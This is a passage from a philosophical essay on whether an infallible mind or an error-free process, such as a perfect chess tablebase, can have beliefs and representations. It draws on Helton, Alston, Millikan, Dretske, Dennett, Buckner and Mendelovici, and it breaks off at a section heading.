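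Neil Van Leeuwen, commenting on that draft, doubted that anyone can infer what a creature can do from what it ought to do. If the owners of a dog named Ireland insist that she ought to come when they call, and she turns out to be deaf, they should conclude that they were wrong about what she ought to do. Helton replied that her case also rests on evidence that people can revise a wide range of their views, and that she would give up her position if they could revise few or none. There may be no such evidence for an unfamiliar process, which would leave open whether the norm applies to it.

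The main objection to Helton's view is that it excludes states that look exactly like beliefs. Helton describes Sheryl, who learns from good evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffers a small brain lesion that leaves her unable to revise this one view. She reads flyers announcing that the market has moved to Sunday, and her friends keep telling her so, yet she still turns up to shop every Friday. She also says that the market is on Fridays and draws conclusions from it. Helton denies that Sheryl believes this, replying that a state can have all these features without being a belief. Her example is Carolyn, a girl in a novel who sincerely maintains that her uncle is a vampire. The fantasy guides much of what Carolyn does, but it helps her cope with her knowledge that he is abusing her. However, Carolyn plausibly knows that the fantasy is false, whereas Sheryl has no competing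 view about the market, so it is more natural to say that Sheryl has a belief she cannot revise.

In Helton's draft, a state that never met counter-evidence automatically passed the test for belief. Michael Bishop objected with a variation on Sheryl's case. Two people have the same lesion and the same view that the market is on Fridays, but one keeps running into evidence against it and the other, by luck, never does. The draft implied that only the lucky one could have a belief, even though the two might be physically identical until the first counter-evidence appeared. Helton responded by changing the test to what *would* happen if there were counter-evidence. On the revised test, neither person believes that the market is on Fridays. An error-free process, however, could have the ability to revise and never use it, just as a glass that nobody ever strikes is still breakable.

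A record without errors therefore doesn't show whether someone has beliefs. An accountant who has never been wrong might be ready to change her mind as soon as the figures went against her, or she might be unable to change it whatever the figures were. On Helton's view, she has beliefs only in the first case.

But responding to evidence can conflict with always being right, because evidence can mislead. A traveller who correctly believes that her train leaves at 9:05 may see a misprinted timetable that says 9:00. If she has little other evidence, she ought to give up her true belief, and she may well form a false one. A rational thinker can always avoid error only if she never encounters strong misleading evidence or always has better evidence against it.

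Helton also allows that a state can be a belief even if there could be no evidence against it, as is perhaps true of the view that nothing is both round and square. Someone who holds such a belief never fails to respond to counter-evidence, and so counts as trivially able to respond to it. By the same reasoning, the tablebase meets the condition. There can be evidence against one of its entries, such as a failed checksum, but a program that cannot take in any evidence, like a stone, never *has* counter-evidence and so never fails to respond to it. This does not make the program a believer, because Helton's condition is only necessary for belief. But to exclude such cases, the condition would have to require a positive ability to respond to evidence of some kind.

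### Two chess programs

Suppose two chess programs have copies of the same correct table, and neither ever throws away a won position. The first chooses each move by looking up the positions one move ahead. The second does the same, but also compares what happens on the board with the entry it relied on. For example, if the entry gave mate in two but a move gave checkmate at once, that would show the entry was wrong, and the program would recompute that part of the table. Because the table is correct, the program never has to do this.

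The difference would appear if someone added one to every distance in both copies. The first program would play as before, but the second would detect that checkmate had come one move earlier than its table predicted and begin correcting the table.

The first program fails Davidson's requirement on every reading. Nothing could surprise it, because no outcome could contradict anything it expects. It also fails Helton's requirement, if meeting that requirement takes a positive ability to revise.

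The second program fails Davidson's requirement as he intended it, because it has no language and almost none of the background beliefs that he thinks every belief needs. It has a much better claim to meeting the requirement on the least demanding reading. Like the infants on the trials with two toys, it compares an expectation with an outcome and finds that they match. It also has an ability to revise that it never uses, though the ability is narrow, since a message that its disk was damaged would not affect it. It is doubtful that so simple a comparison amounts to understanding that one could be wrong, but it would be just as doubtful if the program found a mismatch in every game.

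## The test case of an all-knowing mind

Traditional theism holds that God knows every truth and could not fail to, which makes God infallible by nature, the strongest of the four senses of "never errs". Philosophers of religion have therefore argued longer than anyone else about whether a mind that cannot err has beliefs. Their arguments are about what would be true of such a mind if one existed, so an atheist can judge them as well as a theist can.

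Much of the recent debate goes back to 1965, when Nelson Pike restated an old argument that God's foreknowledge rules out free will. Suppose Jones mows his lawn on Saturday, and God already believed on Friday that he would. Jones could have refrained from mowing only if he had the power to make God's belief false, to make God have believed something else on Friday, or to make God not have existed then. Pike thought Jones could have none of these powers. The argument's focus on belief matters because a belief held on Friday seems to be complete on Friday, whereas whether anyone knew then that Jones would mow depends partly on whether he does mow on Saturday. Pike moved from knowledge to belief by assuming that whoever knows something also believes it.

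In *Does God Have Beliefs?* (1986), Alston rejects that assumption for God. He deals quickly with Thomas Aquinas's view that God understands everything in a single act, not as separate facts. People divide what they know into facts because they cannot take in a whole thing at once and because they need separate facts to reason from. A belief is always a belief *that* something is the case, so knowledge that is not divided into facts contains no beliefs. The rest of Alston's argument assumes that God knows separate facts, as people do.

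### A pointless remark and a false one

Alston uses "believe" broadly, for accepting a proposition, whether or not the acceptance amounts to knowledge. In ordinary speech, the word can seem to exclude knowing. If someone in the kitchen is asked about a noise there and answers, "I believe the tap is leaking," the natural response is to ask whether she can't see if it is. If "believe" always excluded knowing, an all-knowing mind would obviously have no beliefs. Alston doesn't rest his case for that conclusion on this argument. A speaker who says less than she knows gives the impression that she doesn't know more, but that impression need not be part of what "believe" means.

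He then considers a short argument:

1. People need the word "belief" because they sometimes accept something without knowing it.
2. A mind that never accepts anything without knowing it gives nobody a use for the word.
3. So such a mind has no beliefs.

Alston replies that a remark can be pointless and still be true. There is usually no point in telling people "I exist", but it is true whenever anyone says it. Purposes are a closer comparison, because an agent who always succeeds can still have them. People distinguish what someone intends from what she does because plans fail and people lose their nerve. According to theists, God's plans never fail, but they still say that God brought about the fall of Jerusalem *in order to* punish its people.

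This reply works for any process with a perfect record. If a ship's navigator has never been wrong, the crew may stop saying "she believes there are rocks ahead" and just say "there are rocks ahead." They no longer mention her beliefs because they trust them, but she still has them.

Some evidence supports the first line of the short argument. *Knowledge before belief*, a review of work across cognitive science, reports that children represent knowledge earlier than belief. Perhaps, then, people need the idea of belief only once they start keeping track of others' mistakes. But this would explain only when people begin to attribute beliefs, and someone can have beliefs that nobody attributes to her.

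### Direct awareness

Many philosophers now treat knowledge as true belief that meets further conditions, such as being justified. Alston points out that Descartes and Locke thought of it differently, as a kind of seeing in which the fact itself is present to the mind. His own argument uses this older idea:

1. A belief is a state that could be the same if its content were false.
2. Direct awareness of a fact could not exist without the fact, because the fact is part of it.
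3. So knowledge that consists in direct awareness is not a kind of belief.
4. Direct awareness is the best way of knowing, since nothing stands between the knower and the fact that could distort it.
5. A perfect knower knows everything in the best way and has no need of any other.
6. So a perfect knower has no beliefs.

Suppose a mother believes that her son is asleep upstairs. Her state of mind could be exactly the same if he had climbed out of the window. Direct awareness of his being asleep, by contrast, would be impossible unless he were asleep.

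Alston allows an exception to line 1. His belief that he believes something could not be false, but he attributes this to its unusual content and says that nothing about belief *as such* guarantees truth. A critic can ask why the nature of the believer couldn't guarantee it too. God's beliefs would then be the same kind of state as anyone else's, but infallible because they were God's. Some of Pike's opponents hold a similar view. They say that since God cannot be mistaken, God's believing on Friday that Jones will mow depends on what Jones does on Saturday just as much as God's knowing it does. So lines 1 to 3 show that there could be knowledge without belief, but not that belief requires the possibility of error. Alston needs lines 4 and 5 to rule out infallible beliefs.

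Alston also faces an old objection to direct awareness. To be aware that a rose is red, one has to apply the concept *red* to it, and that seems to be judging that the rose is red. Alston accepts this for human beings, but says that God can apply the concept without having a belief "intrinsically capable of being false", because God is infallible. This is the weakest step in his argument, because if applying a concept means taking something to be the case, a mind that cannot be wrong does this as much as any other. Alston can define beliefs as states capable of falsehood, but he had agreed to use the word for acceptance in general, which doesn't require that a belief could be false.

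### What belief is for

Alston thinks human knowledge cannot consist in direct awareness, for two reasons. People can attend to only one or two facts at a time, yet they know that two and two make four while thinking about lunch. They also know about history, distant countries and the structure of matter, none of which is ever directly present to them. They therefore need beliefs, which they can keep when they are not directly aware of the facts. A mind that was directly aware of every fact at every moment would have neither problem.

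He applies this to the main accounts of belief. If believing is a mental act of assenting to a proposition, a mind that already has the facts gains nothing by assenting. If belief involves an inner representation, such a mind doesn't need one, because it has the facts themselves.

Dispositions to act are a harder case for Alston. In the Bible, God is disposed to send plagues on Egypt unless Pharaoh frees the Israelites. In a human being, that disposition would be part of believing that the Israelites were captives. Alston agrees that God has the disposition but says that God's knowledge is enough to explain it. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that believing something just *is* having the right dispositions, whatever produces them. Alston also says that belief and knowledge guide action equally. On a dispositional account, then, an all-knowing mind probably has beliefs, although it could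 never be surprised to find one of them false.

Like the short argument, line 5 moves from not needing beliefs to not having them, but it concerns whether *having* beliefs is pointless rather than whether *mentioning* them is. A perfect being presumably has no useless states, so the move is reasonable for God. It is not reasonable for anything that evolved or that engineers built, since people have wisdom teeth and programs contain code that never runs.

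### Knowledge without belief in human beings

Alston's conclusion would be easier to accept if people sometimes knew things without believing them. In a famous case from Colin Radford, a nervous student gives the right date in a history exam but thinks he is guessing. He learned the date and has remembered it, so perhaps he knows it, but he does not seem to believe it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, in *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*, give five cases of knowledge without clear belief and evidence that many people share their intuitions about them. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, add four studies and conclude that belief requires mental assent while knowledge does not.

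Defenders of the usual view reply that the student does believe the date in the dispositional sense, and people surveyed tend to agree when the questions bring out that sense. The dispute may partly be about two uses of the word "belief". The student's case is persuasive because he lacks conviction, whereas an all-knowing mind is certain of everything it knows. His case is therefore a reason to doubt Pike's assumption that whoever knows something also believes it, but not a reason to think that a mind without doubts would have no beliefs.

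### Does a perfect knower need representations?

Hasker (1988), in *Yes, God has Beliefs!*, admits that most religious people would find talk of God's beliefs strange, because they would say that God knows things rather than believes them. He defends such talk anyway. As Jackson and Mooney explain in *Probing the mind of God* (2022), he argues that if God exists in time, God can be directly aware only of the present, and so needs representations of the past and the future. Hasker adds that the present has no duration, so it would be odd for God to represent an event before and after it happens but not at the instant when it does.

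Jackson and Mooney mention two replies. Perhaps the past and the future exist as much as the present does, and God is aware of all three. This reply works if that view of time is right. Or perhaps only the present exists, but it includes facts such as the present truth of the proposition that Abraham Lincoln was tall, and God is directly aware of those facts. This reply gives up much of what Alston wanted, because God would no longer be aware of Lincoln's being tall, only of the truth of a proposition about him. Regarding a proposition as true is very close to what philosophers ordinarily mean by believing it.

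Dickinson (2017), in *God knows*, offers a theory on which God has beliefs and still cannot be wrong. He thinks direct awareness is not enough for knowledge. Infants, and people who see something at the edge of their vision, seem to be aware of things without knowing anything about them, because they haven't formed a thought about what they see. On his theory, God is directly aware of a fact, a thought or belief about it, and the correspondence between the two. Nobody can be directly aware of a correspondence that isn't there, so a belief accompanied by this awareness must be true.

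Saeedimehr (2020) defends Alston in *Divine knowledge as direct awareness*. According to Jackson and Mooney, he replies that awareness falls short of knowledge in Dickinson's examples only because it comes through imperfect sense organs, and that perfect awareness might need no accompanying thought. Jackson and Mooney find this hard to settle, since no human knows what perfect awareness would be like. But to show that infallible belief is possible, Dickinson needs only a consistent account of a mind whose beliefs cannot be false, not a refutation of Alston. Saeedimehr's reply does not show that account to be inconsistent.

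George Mavrodes questions whether direct awareness is the best way of knowing. Direct awareness makes God's knowledge depend on things other than God, which he considers an imperfection, so he suggests that God might know things by inference instead. Jackson and Mooney answer that this dependence is harmless if the world in turn depends on God. They add that a mind that knew things by inference would need beliefs or something like them.

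### Certainty and chance

An all-knowing mind may be able to do without credences as well as beliefs. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that philosophers use to measure how confident someone is in a claim. For example, people have a higher credence that two and two make four than that it will rain tomorrow. Jackson and Mooney compare four views of God's mind, on which it contains only beliefs, only credences, both, or neither. Alston holds that it contains neither.

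Jackson and Mooney argue that if God had only beliefs, nothing would specify how certain God is. If God had only credences, God would represent the world but, oddly, have no beliefs. If God has both, one might reduce to the other. For example, believing something might just be having a credence in it above some threshold. Jackson and Mooney test this idea by assuming open theism, the view of some theologians that even God does not know future events that nothing yet determines. Suppose Sam nearly always has Cheerios for breakfast, and the chance that she will tomorrow is 0.999. God's credence should match that chance. If the threshold for belief is 0.9, God also believes that she will have Cheerios, and that belief might turn out false.

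An infallible mind therefore can't have a threshold below 1. Jackson and Mooney prefer two other versions of the combined view. On the first, God believes something only if God's credence in it is 1. On the second, a credence is itself a belief about probability, so being 0.5 confident of heads is believing that the probability of heads is 0.5. They also consider Alston's view a serious contender.

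The Cheerios case applies to finite processes too. A backgammon program that assigns every throw of the dice its true probability makes no error when it loses to an unlikely throw. It can avoid false beliefs without knowing how the dice will land, as long as it has no outright belief about the next throw. It is harder to treat its probabilities as beliefs. Critics of the second version point out that a dog can be more confident that Bob will feed it than that John will, even though the dog has no concept of probability. The program arguably lacks that concept too, whereas an all-knowing mind would have it.

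### Processes that work through signals

Alston's positive argument does not apply to finite processes. Suppose a chess robot sees the board through a camera. When the rook is on a1, light from it reaches the sensor, and the processor stores a code for "rook on a1". With a faulty sensor, the robot could store the same code when the rook was on a2. Even if the laws of nature ruled out every such fault, the code would still be distinct from the fact that the rook is on a1. Alston requires the fact to be *part* of the state of knowing, and no process that works through signals or stored data meets that requirement, however reliable it is.

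The entries in an endgame tablebase are slightly different, because a won position could not have been a draw. But a disk could hold the same mark for "win" in the place for a drawn position. The checkmate the program is heading for may also be twenty moves away, so it still needs the map, for the same reason people do. Alston's reason for denying beliefs to God therefore does not apply to the program, though this does not show that its entries are beliefs.

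Online chess may look like an exception. If two people play on a website, there is no wooden board, and the position simply *is* what the site's computer has on record. A program running on that computer would have the fact itself inside it. But having a fact inside it is not the same as being aware of it, as a stone isn't aware of its own weight. The record also contains only the position, and the program has to look elsewhere to find out which moves win. (A person's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing may be a better exception, but it raises the question of how belief differs from desire.)

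Even if a finite process can have beliefs, it is not obvious which of the truths available to it count as beliefs. Hughes (1997), in *Belief, Foreknowledge, and Theological Fatalism*, reports that critics have called Alston's approach special pleading about God's mind. David Hunt tried to avoid the charge by treating God's beliefs like human ones. He claims that someone already believes a thing if she has secure access to it, meaning she can bring it to mind quickly and at will. On this view, a woman who could work out in a moment that today is Monday already believes it, even if nothing in her mind represents it yet, but she doesn't believe it if she would have to find a newspaper first.

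Hughes thinks Hunt confuses having a belief with being disposed to form one. He imagines a man who knows facts that imply his wife murdered her first husband but has never put them together. The man would quickly draw the conclusion if he considered the matter, so he has secure access to it. But he may go on trusting her completely, so it is hard to accept that he already believes it. For Hughes, a belief has to be in the believer's mind, and the believer must at some time have understood and assented to it.

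A chess program could store no table and instead work out the result of each endgame position perfectly, and almost instantly, when the position arises. By Hunt's standard, this program has as good a claim to beliefs about positions that have not yet come up as a program with a complete table. By Hughes's standard, neither has much of a claim, because it is doubtful that either program understands or assents to anything. A stored entry for a position that never comes up resembles the husband's missing conclusion in one way, since it affects nothing the program does. But the entry is already on the disk, and whether this difference matters depends on what makes a mark on a disk represent a position.

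## Whether representation requires the possibility of misrepresentation

A mental state or a mark on a disk represents something if it is about that thing, as a map is about a town. It misrepresents if it represents the world as being a way it is not. So we have to know what a process's states are about before we can tell whether it ever misrepresents, and philosophers disagree about what determines this.

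One simple proposal is that a state means whatever causes it. If cows regularly produce a certain state in someone's brain, that state means *cow*. The proposal is attractive because scientists can study causes without assuming that anything has a meaning, but it makes mistakes impossible.

### How a theory of meaning can abolish error

Suppose a woman looks across a foggy field at a horse and goes into the state that cows usually cause in her. We would ordinarily say she has mistaken the horse for a cow. But on the simple proposal, her state means *cow or horse*, because a horse caused it this time, and she is right because the animal is one or the other. The same reasoning turns any other mistake into a correct report of something broader. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or").

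The disjunction problem can arise even when nobody has made a mistake, so it is not quite the same as the problem of explaining false beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of dogs. The question caused the thought, so a causal theory has to explain why the thought doesn't mean *dog or question about Fido*.

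The disjunction problem also affects what it means to say that a process never errs. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off three times in a week, once each for smoke, shower steam and dust from a drill. Its owner counts two false alarms. If the alarm means *smoke, steam or dust*, its record is perfect, but it works no better than before and its owner learns less from hearing it. A perfect record is therefore evidence of a good process only if something other than the record determines what the process's states mean.

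Devitt (1991), in *Naturalistic representation*, distinguishes two possible reasons for a lack of error. Things might be a certain way because someone thinks they are, or thought might depend so closely on reality that the two can't differ. Only the first conflicts with realism, the view that the world does not depend on what anyone thinks about it. The smoke alarm is an example of the second. Giving its signal a broader meaning guarantees that the signal is correct, but doesn't turn steam into smoke.

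The chess tablebase is a less artificial example. Suppose it lists a win for Black in the composed problem where White saves the game by castling, a move the table ignores. The entry is false if it means *Black wins*, but true if it means *Black wins when castling is impossible*, and on the second reading the table may contain no errors.

Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, was to rank the causes by dependence. Horses in fog produce the woman's state only because cows do, but cows would still produce it if horses did not. The state therefore means *cow*, and the woman is mistaken when a horse produces it.

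Fodor's ranking does not obviously require any mistakes, although Daniel Dennett suggested "No representation without misrepresentation" as a motto for him. As Mendelovici (2012) states the theory in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, anything *else* that produces the state must do so only because cows do. If nothing else produces it, this condition is met, and a woman who never confuses cows with other animals still means *cow*. Dennett questions how Fodor can establish that the basic connection is with cows and not with anything that looks sufficiently like a cow, a problem that is just as pressing when the woman has never made a mistake.

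### The bacterium and the magnet

Fred Dretske's solution depends on functions. If a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, people still take the ring to mean that someone is at the button. Feser (2010) explains that they do so because the doorbell's function is to signal that someone has pushed it. People's purposes give the doorbell that function. Dretske wanted functions that didn't depend on such purposes, so he turned to living things.

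Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so bacteria that swim towards magnetic north also swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes what happens if someone holds a magnet close to one of these bacteria. The bacterium follows the magnet's field up into the oxygen and dies.

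If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly, and the bacterium died without misrepresenting anything. If their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, they misrepresented it. The magnetosomes respond only to magnetism, but they help the bacterium only by guiding it to oxygen-free water. Dretske thought that nothing about so simple an organism determines which of the two they represent.

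He thought the states of more complex organisms do represent something definite, because these organisms can detect the same thing in several ways. Richardson imagines a bacterium that also has a light sensor. Surface water is brighter, so either the magnetic sensor or the light sensor can put the bacterium into the state that makes it swim away. Since either sensor is enough on its own, the state is not tied to magnetism or to light. Both are connected with oxygen-rich water, so that is what the state represents.

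But perhaps the state means *a certain magnetic field or bright light*. Then neither a magnet nor a lamp could make the bacterium misrepresent. Dretske replies that an organism capable of associative learning can add to the list of things that trigger a state. For example, an organism that avoids oxygen might learn to avoid warmth too if warm water usually contains oxygen. Yet people don't usually think the meaning of a state changes whenever its owner learns a new sign of the same thing. A child who learns that cows moo still means *cow* by "cow". If the meaning stays the same while the list grows, the state can't mean whatever is on the list.

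This is convincing for the child, who shares the word with other speakers, but less so for the bacterium. Someone who thought its state meant *field or light* can say that it now means *field, light or warmth*, so Dretske needs an independent reason to think that the meaning hasn't changed. Richardson notes that the argument from several sensors depends on the argument from learning, so if learning fails to rule out the list, so does the extra sensor. The distality problem is the question of which link in a causal chain a state represents, in this case the field or the oxygen beyond it. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving it together with the disjunction problem "the hard problem" for theories that rely purely on causes and probabilities.

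In later work, Dretske held that these functions come from learning. Richardson illustrates this with his cat Zoey, who has an inner state that accompanies the sound of food falling into her dish. As a kitten, she found food when she investigated the dish after that sound, so the state came to make her run to the dish. In this way, it acquired the function of indicating that sound. If the sound of marbles later triggers the state, Zoey misrepresents what she hears.

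In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) presents a dilemma about how reliable an inner state has to be while the animal is learning. Dretske's earlier version of the theory required perfect reliability, meaning that the probability of the indicated condition given the state had to be 1. A state therefore got its content from a period without error, and error became possible only once the animal left the conditions in which it had learned. But animals make mistakes while they learn, and human experts keep improving for decades. If Dretske requires less than perfect reliability, the state correlates with too many things at once. A bird's feeding response might correlate more or less reliably with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and the theory gives no way to choose between them.

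Fodor also wondered when learning is supposed to end. Slater (1990) concludes in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Godfrey-Smith (1992) thinks in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that the way it fails points to a better theory.

These objections matter less for an animal that really did learn without a mistake and never made one afterwards. On the strict version, its states have content. But perfect reliability doesn't determine which of two things a state represents if the two always occur together, as magnetic north and oxygen-free water do wherever there are no stray magnets.

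### Proper function

In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) defines the proper function of a part or state as what evolution, training or a designer selected it to do, whether or not it does it. A heart that has stopped still has the proper function of pumping blood. A device may fail when it has to work in conditions that are not normal for performing its function.

Ruth Millikan looks at how the organism uses a state, and not just at what produces it. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, explains what this implies for the bacteria. Evolution selected magnetosomes because they moved bacteria away from oxygen, so a magnetosome's position means roughly *this way is away from the oxygen*. When the magnet points the bacterium towards the surface, this is false. (The position might also be an instruction to swim that way, and perhaps it is both.)

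In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. Each call is true when that response helps the monkeys survive, so the calls mean that there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively. The analysis does not depend on how often a monkey raises a false alarm.

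Millikan's theory also doesn't require a state to have ever been false. A population of these bacteria might never have come near a stray magnet, so that every one of them had always swum away from the oxygen. Evolution would still have selected their magnetosomes for moving them in that direction. Selection needs some variation in success, so other bacteria, without magnetosomes, would presumably have swum at random and died in greater numbers. Their deaths would explain why magnetosomes have a function, even if no magnetosome had ever misrepresented anything.

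If the laws of nature guaranteed that magnetic north always led to oxygen-free water, that no other magnets could exist and that magnetosomes could not jam, the mechanism could not fail. But its history would be the same, so its function would be too. Its state would still represent *away from the oxygen* rather than *north*. The bacteria survive because they avoid oxygen, and swimming north helps only because it takes them away from it. This explanation would hold even if the two directions could never differ. On Millikan's theory, therefore, a state can have a truth condition even if it cannot be false.

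The theory also helps explain how a tablebase entry can be about a chess position that has never come up. A purely causal theory has difficulty with this because such a position has caused nothing. But Millikan allows a thing to derive its function from the device that produces it. The makers of a tablebase designed its generating program to give each position an entry that matches its result, so even an entry for a position that no one will ever look at has the function of matching that position's result.

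On Millikan's theory, a state without the right kind of history can't represent anything. If a bacterium identical to the others came together by chance, its magnetosomes would have no proper function and would represent nothing until selection had acted on its descendants. An all-knowing mind that was neither designed nor evolved would have no proper functions either. Theists who think God has beliefs may reasonably take this as an objection to the theory. But the theory excludes such a mind because it lacks the right history, and it would also exclude a fallible mind that lacked one.

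### The same machine with a different job

Dennett agrees with Millikan that selection gives states their functions, but he doubts that it always gives them a definite meaning. His example is a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state Dennett calls Q, and the machine then accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, which counts as a mistake.

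Suppose the machine goes to Panama. It also accepts quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, which have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters because American mints struck them from the same stock. If a Panamanian drinks company has chosen the machine to accept quarter-balboas, accepting one is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, Dennett says, its first response there means nothing until someone starts using it to accept quarter-balboas.

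If the machine had only ever received genuine quarters in the United States, it would have a perfect record there. If tourists in Panama fed it only US quarters, it would make a mistake every time, even though it would be responding to the same coins in the same way. A description of the mechanism alone therefore doesn't determine whether it errs. Similarly, the tablebase may be error-free as a record of chess without castling, but it makes mistakes if a website uses it to evaluate composed problems in which castling is allowed.

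Few philosophers would object to this account of a drinks machine, but they disagree about whether it also applies to people. Fodor and Dretske hold that there is always a fact about what a person means, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett replies that natural selection gave people's inner states whatever functions they have, without any plans or intentions that someone could consult in a difficult case. He concludes that when two accounts of a state's function are equally well supported, no further fact settles which is correct.

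Dennett discusses a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. The signal from its eye is false if it means *fly*, but true if it means *small dark moving thing*, in which case the fault lies later in the frog's brain. Someone who broadens the meaning at each stage can interpret the whole frog as never erring. On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact about whether the frog's eye made a mistake.

Some interpretations are still better than others. Nobody has reason to think that Q means it will rain tomorrow. Nor could Q mean *whatever puts this machine into Q*. Nobody could select a machine for signalling that, because every machine does so equally well, including a broken one. An interpretation that makes error impossible by definition therefore never states a thing's function. Dennett's argument leaves room for uncertainty about whether the frog's signal means *fly* or *small dark moving thing*,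 but either could be false, since the frog's eye could also send the signal when nothing was there.

### A learner with nothing left to correct

Dretske and Millikan explain what a state means by its past, while Buckner explains it by the corrections an animal is disposed to make in the future. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so her past doesn't show that she meant *cat* rather than *cat or tiger*. But children who make this mistake usually learn from it and end up applying the idea only to cats. Buckner thinks her idea already meant *cat* because she was disposed to correct it in this way.

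Buckner's proposed mechanism is learning from failed predictions. A duckhunter takes a plastic decoy for a duck and expects it to quack and have feathers. When it doesn't, the hunter learns to rely more on quacking and less on shape. Buckner uses a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, to show how this could work. The model is a network that predicts its own next sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. It has fewer internal units than inputs, so it can't memorise everything and has to rely on patterns that predict many things at once. These patterns tend to correspond to stable kinds of thing in the environment, such as cats or ducks.

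Buckner's account appears circular, because errors are supposed to fix content and content is supposed to determine what counts as an error. He replies that the hunter only notices that the decoy lacks particular features he expected, such as quacking, and doesn't compare it with the final meaning of *duck*. By learning from many such failed expectations, the hunter gradually develops a stable way of sorting things, and the content is whatever he would then sort them by.

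Fodor observed that frogs are prepared to go on snapping at pellets "forever". Buckner concludes that neither frogs nor the magnetic bacteria have the kind of content his theory describes, since they can't learn from their failures. He still allows them simpler kinds of content that come from evolution or basic learning.

Now suppose a birdwatcher has become so good that none of her predictions about ducks fails. She has no more corrections to make, so it might seem that her idea of a duck lost its content when she became perfect. Buckner's definition avoids this result by saying that a state's content is what learning would probably lead it to indicate better, "if it is revised at all". If an illness made the birdwatcher start to confuse ducks with decoys, her failed predictions would lead her back to ducks. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is similar, since it isn't rolling anywhere but would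 roll back if someone pushed it. (Strictly, an idea that already picks out ducks perfectly can't come to pick them out *better*, so the definition needs a slightly generous reading.)

Buckner insists on the difference between the birdwatcher, who has no mistakes to correct, and the frog, which cannot correct any. If an animal could never improve even with clear evidence of its mistakes, he thinks we should not credit it with content beyond what it can distinguish at its best. By the same reasoning, a chess program that checks its table against the game and can recompute it has some claim to such content, unlike one that only looks up moves in the table, even if neither ever makes a mistake.

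Buckner's theory is unclear about learners who cannot err. If no illness, accident or misleading evidence could make the birdwatcher go wrong, there may be no fact about how she would probably recover. Her inability to err might then deprive her ideas of this kind of content, a consequence that Millikan's theory does not have. Buckner could say that her ideas mean whatever they perfectly distinguish, but he would then be relying on her present abilities rather than her future corrections.

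### Being wrong in the same way every time

Mendelovici thinks that a mental state can misrepresent things in the same way every time, so a learner whose predictions never fail might still have false states. This is similar to the difference between reliability and validity in statistics. A test is reliable if it gives roughly the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The SAT, an American college entrance test, would be reliable but not valid if, as some critics say, students get similar scores whenever they take it but the scores are bad at predicting success in college.

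She defines *reliable misrepresentation* by three conditions: a state represents things as having some property, most or all of those things lack it, and the state would misrepresent them in the same way in similar circumstances. Colour vision may be an example. Some philosophers think objects don't have the simple colours people see in them, only surfaces that reflect light in complicated ways. If they are right, everyone who sees a red car is wrong about its colour. But the car looks red every time, so its owner can still use the colour to find it in a car park.

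Taste could work in the same way. Suppose nothing is really sweet or bitter. Foods that taste sweet would still contain sugar, and many that taste bitter would still contain poisons. An animal that ate what tasted sweet and avoided what tasted bitter would live longer because it represented the two differently, even though it represented both wrongly. Its sense of taste might never fail by the standard of survival.

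Consistent error poses a different difficulty from the disjunction problem. A theory solves the disjunction problem if it can explain how someone occasionally mistakes a horse for a cow. It identifies the conditions that give the state its meaning, such as those in which the state helped the animal's ancestors, and treats the horse as an exception. But a state that is wrong every time is wrong in those conditions too. On Millikan's theory, a useful taste that had always occurred with sugar would mean *sugar*, and so be true. The theory allows consistent error only if the environment has changed, and then only until selection gives the state a new function. Buckner faces a similar difficulty, because on his theory states mean whatever a successful learner settles on.

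Mendelovici thinks these theories make it too easy to prove that the world is as it appears. If seeing colours is useful, and a useful state can't be consistently wrong, then objects have the colours people see in them. But someone who wants to know whether objects have those colours should presumably examine the objects, not the usefulness of seeing them that way.

Defenders of the theories can reply that people were never wrong about colour, since a sensation of red represents a complicated way of reflecting light, whatever people assume about it. Mendelovici answers that there is other evidence of what a state represents, including how things seem to people and which mistakes they make. For example, someone who finds a dictionary heavy may infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. This inference makes sense if the sensation represents weight as belonging to the book alone, rather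 than as depending on the earth's gravity. She claims only that a theory of representation should leave open whether the sensation is false.

The chess table raises the same question, since it still produces perfect play with every distance to mate one move too high. An entry that means *mate in thirteen* is false if mate is twelve moves away. Someone who thinks that an entry's use in choosing moves fixes its meaning can say that it means only *closer to mate than the entries with higher numbers*, which is true. But if the program also displays the number, spectators will expect the game to last one move longer than it does. For this second use, the number itself has to be right.

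## What skill answers to, if not truth

A chess table with every distance to mate one too high contains many falsehoods, yet the program that uses it plays perfectly. "Perfectly" here is a judgment about skill. Horst explains in *Is Epistemic Competence a Skill?* that such standards come from the aim of chess, which is to checkmate the opponent, together with the rules. The right move in a position is the permissible one that best serves that aim. A move can be right or wrong in this sense without being true or false. It is less clear whether anything in the *player* has to be true or false for her moves to count as skilful.

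### "Art does not deliberate"

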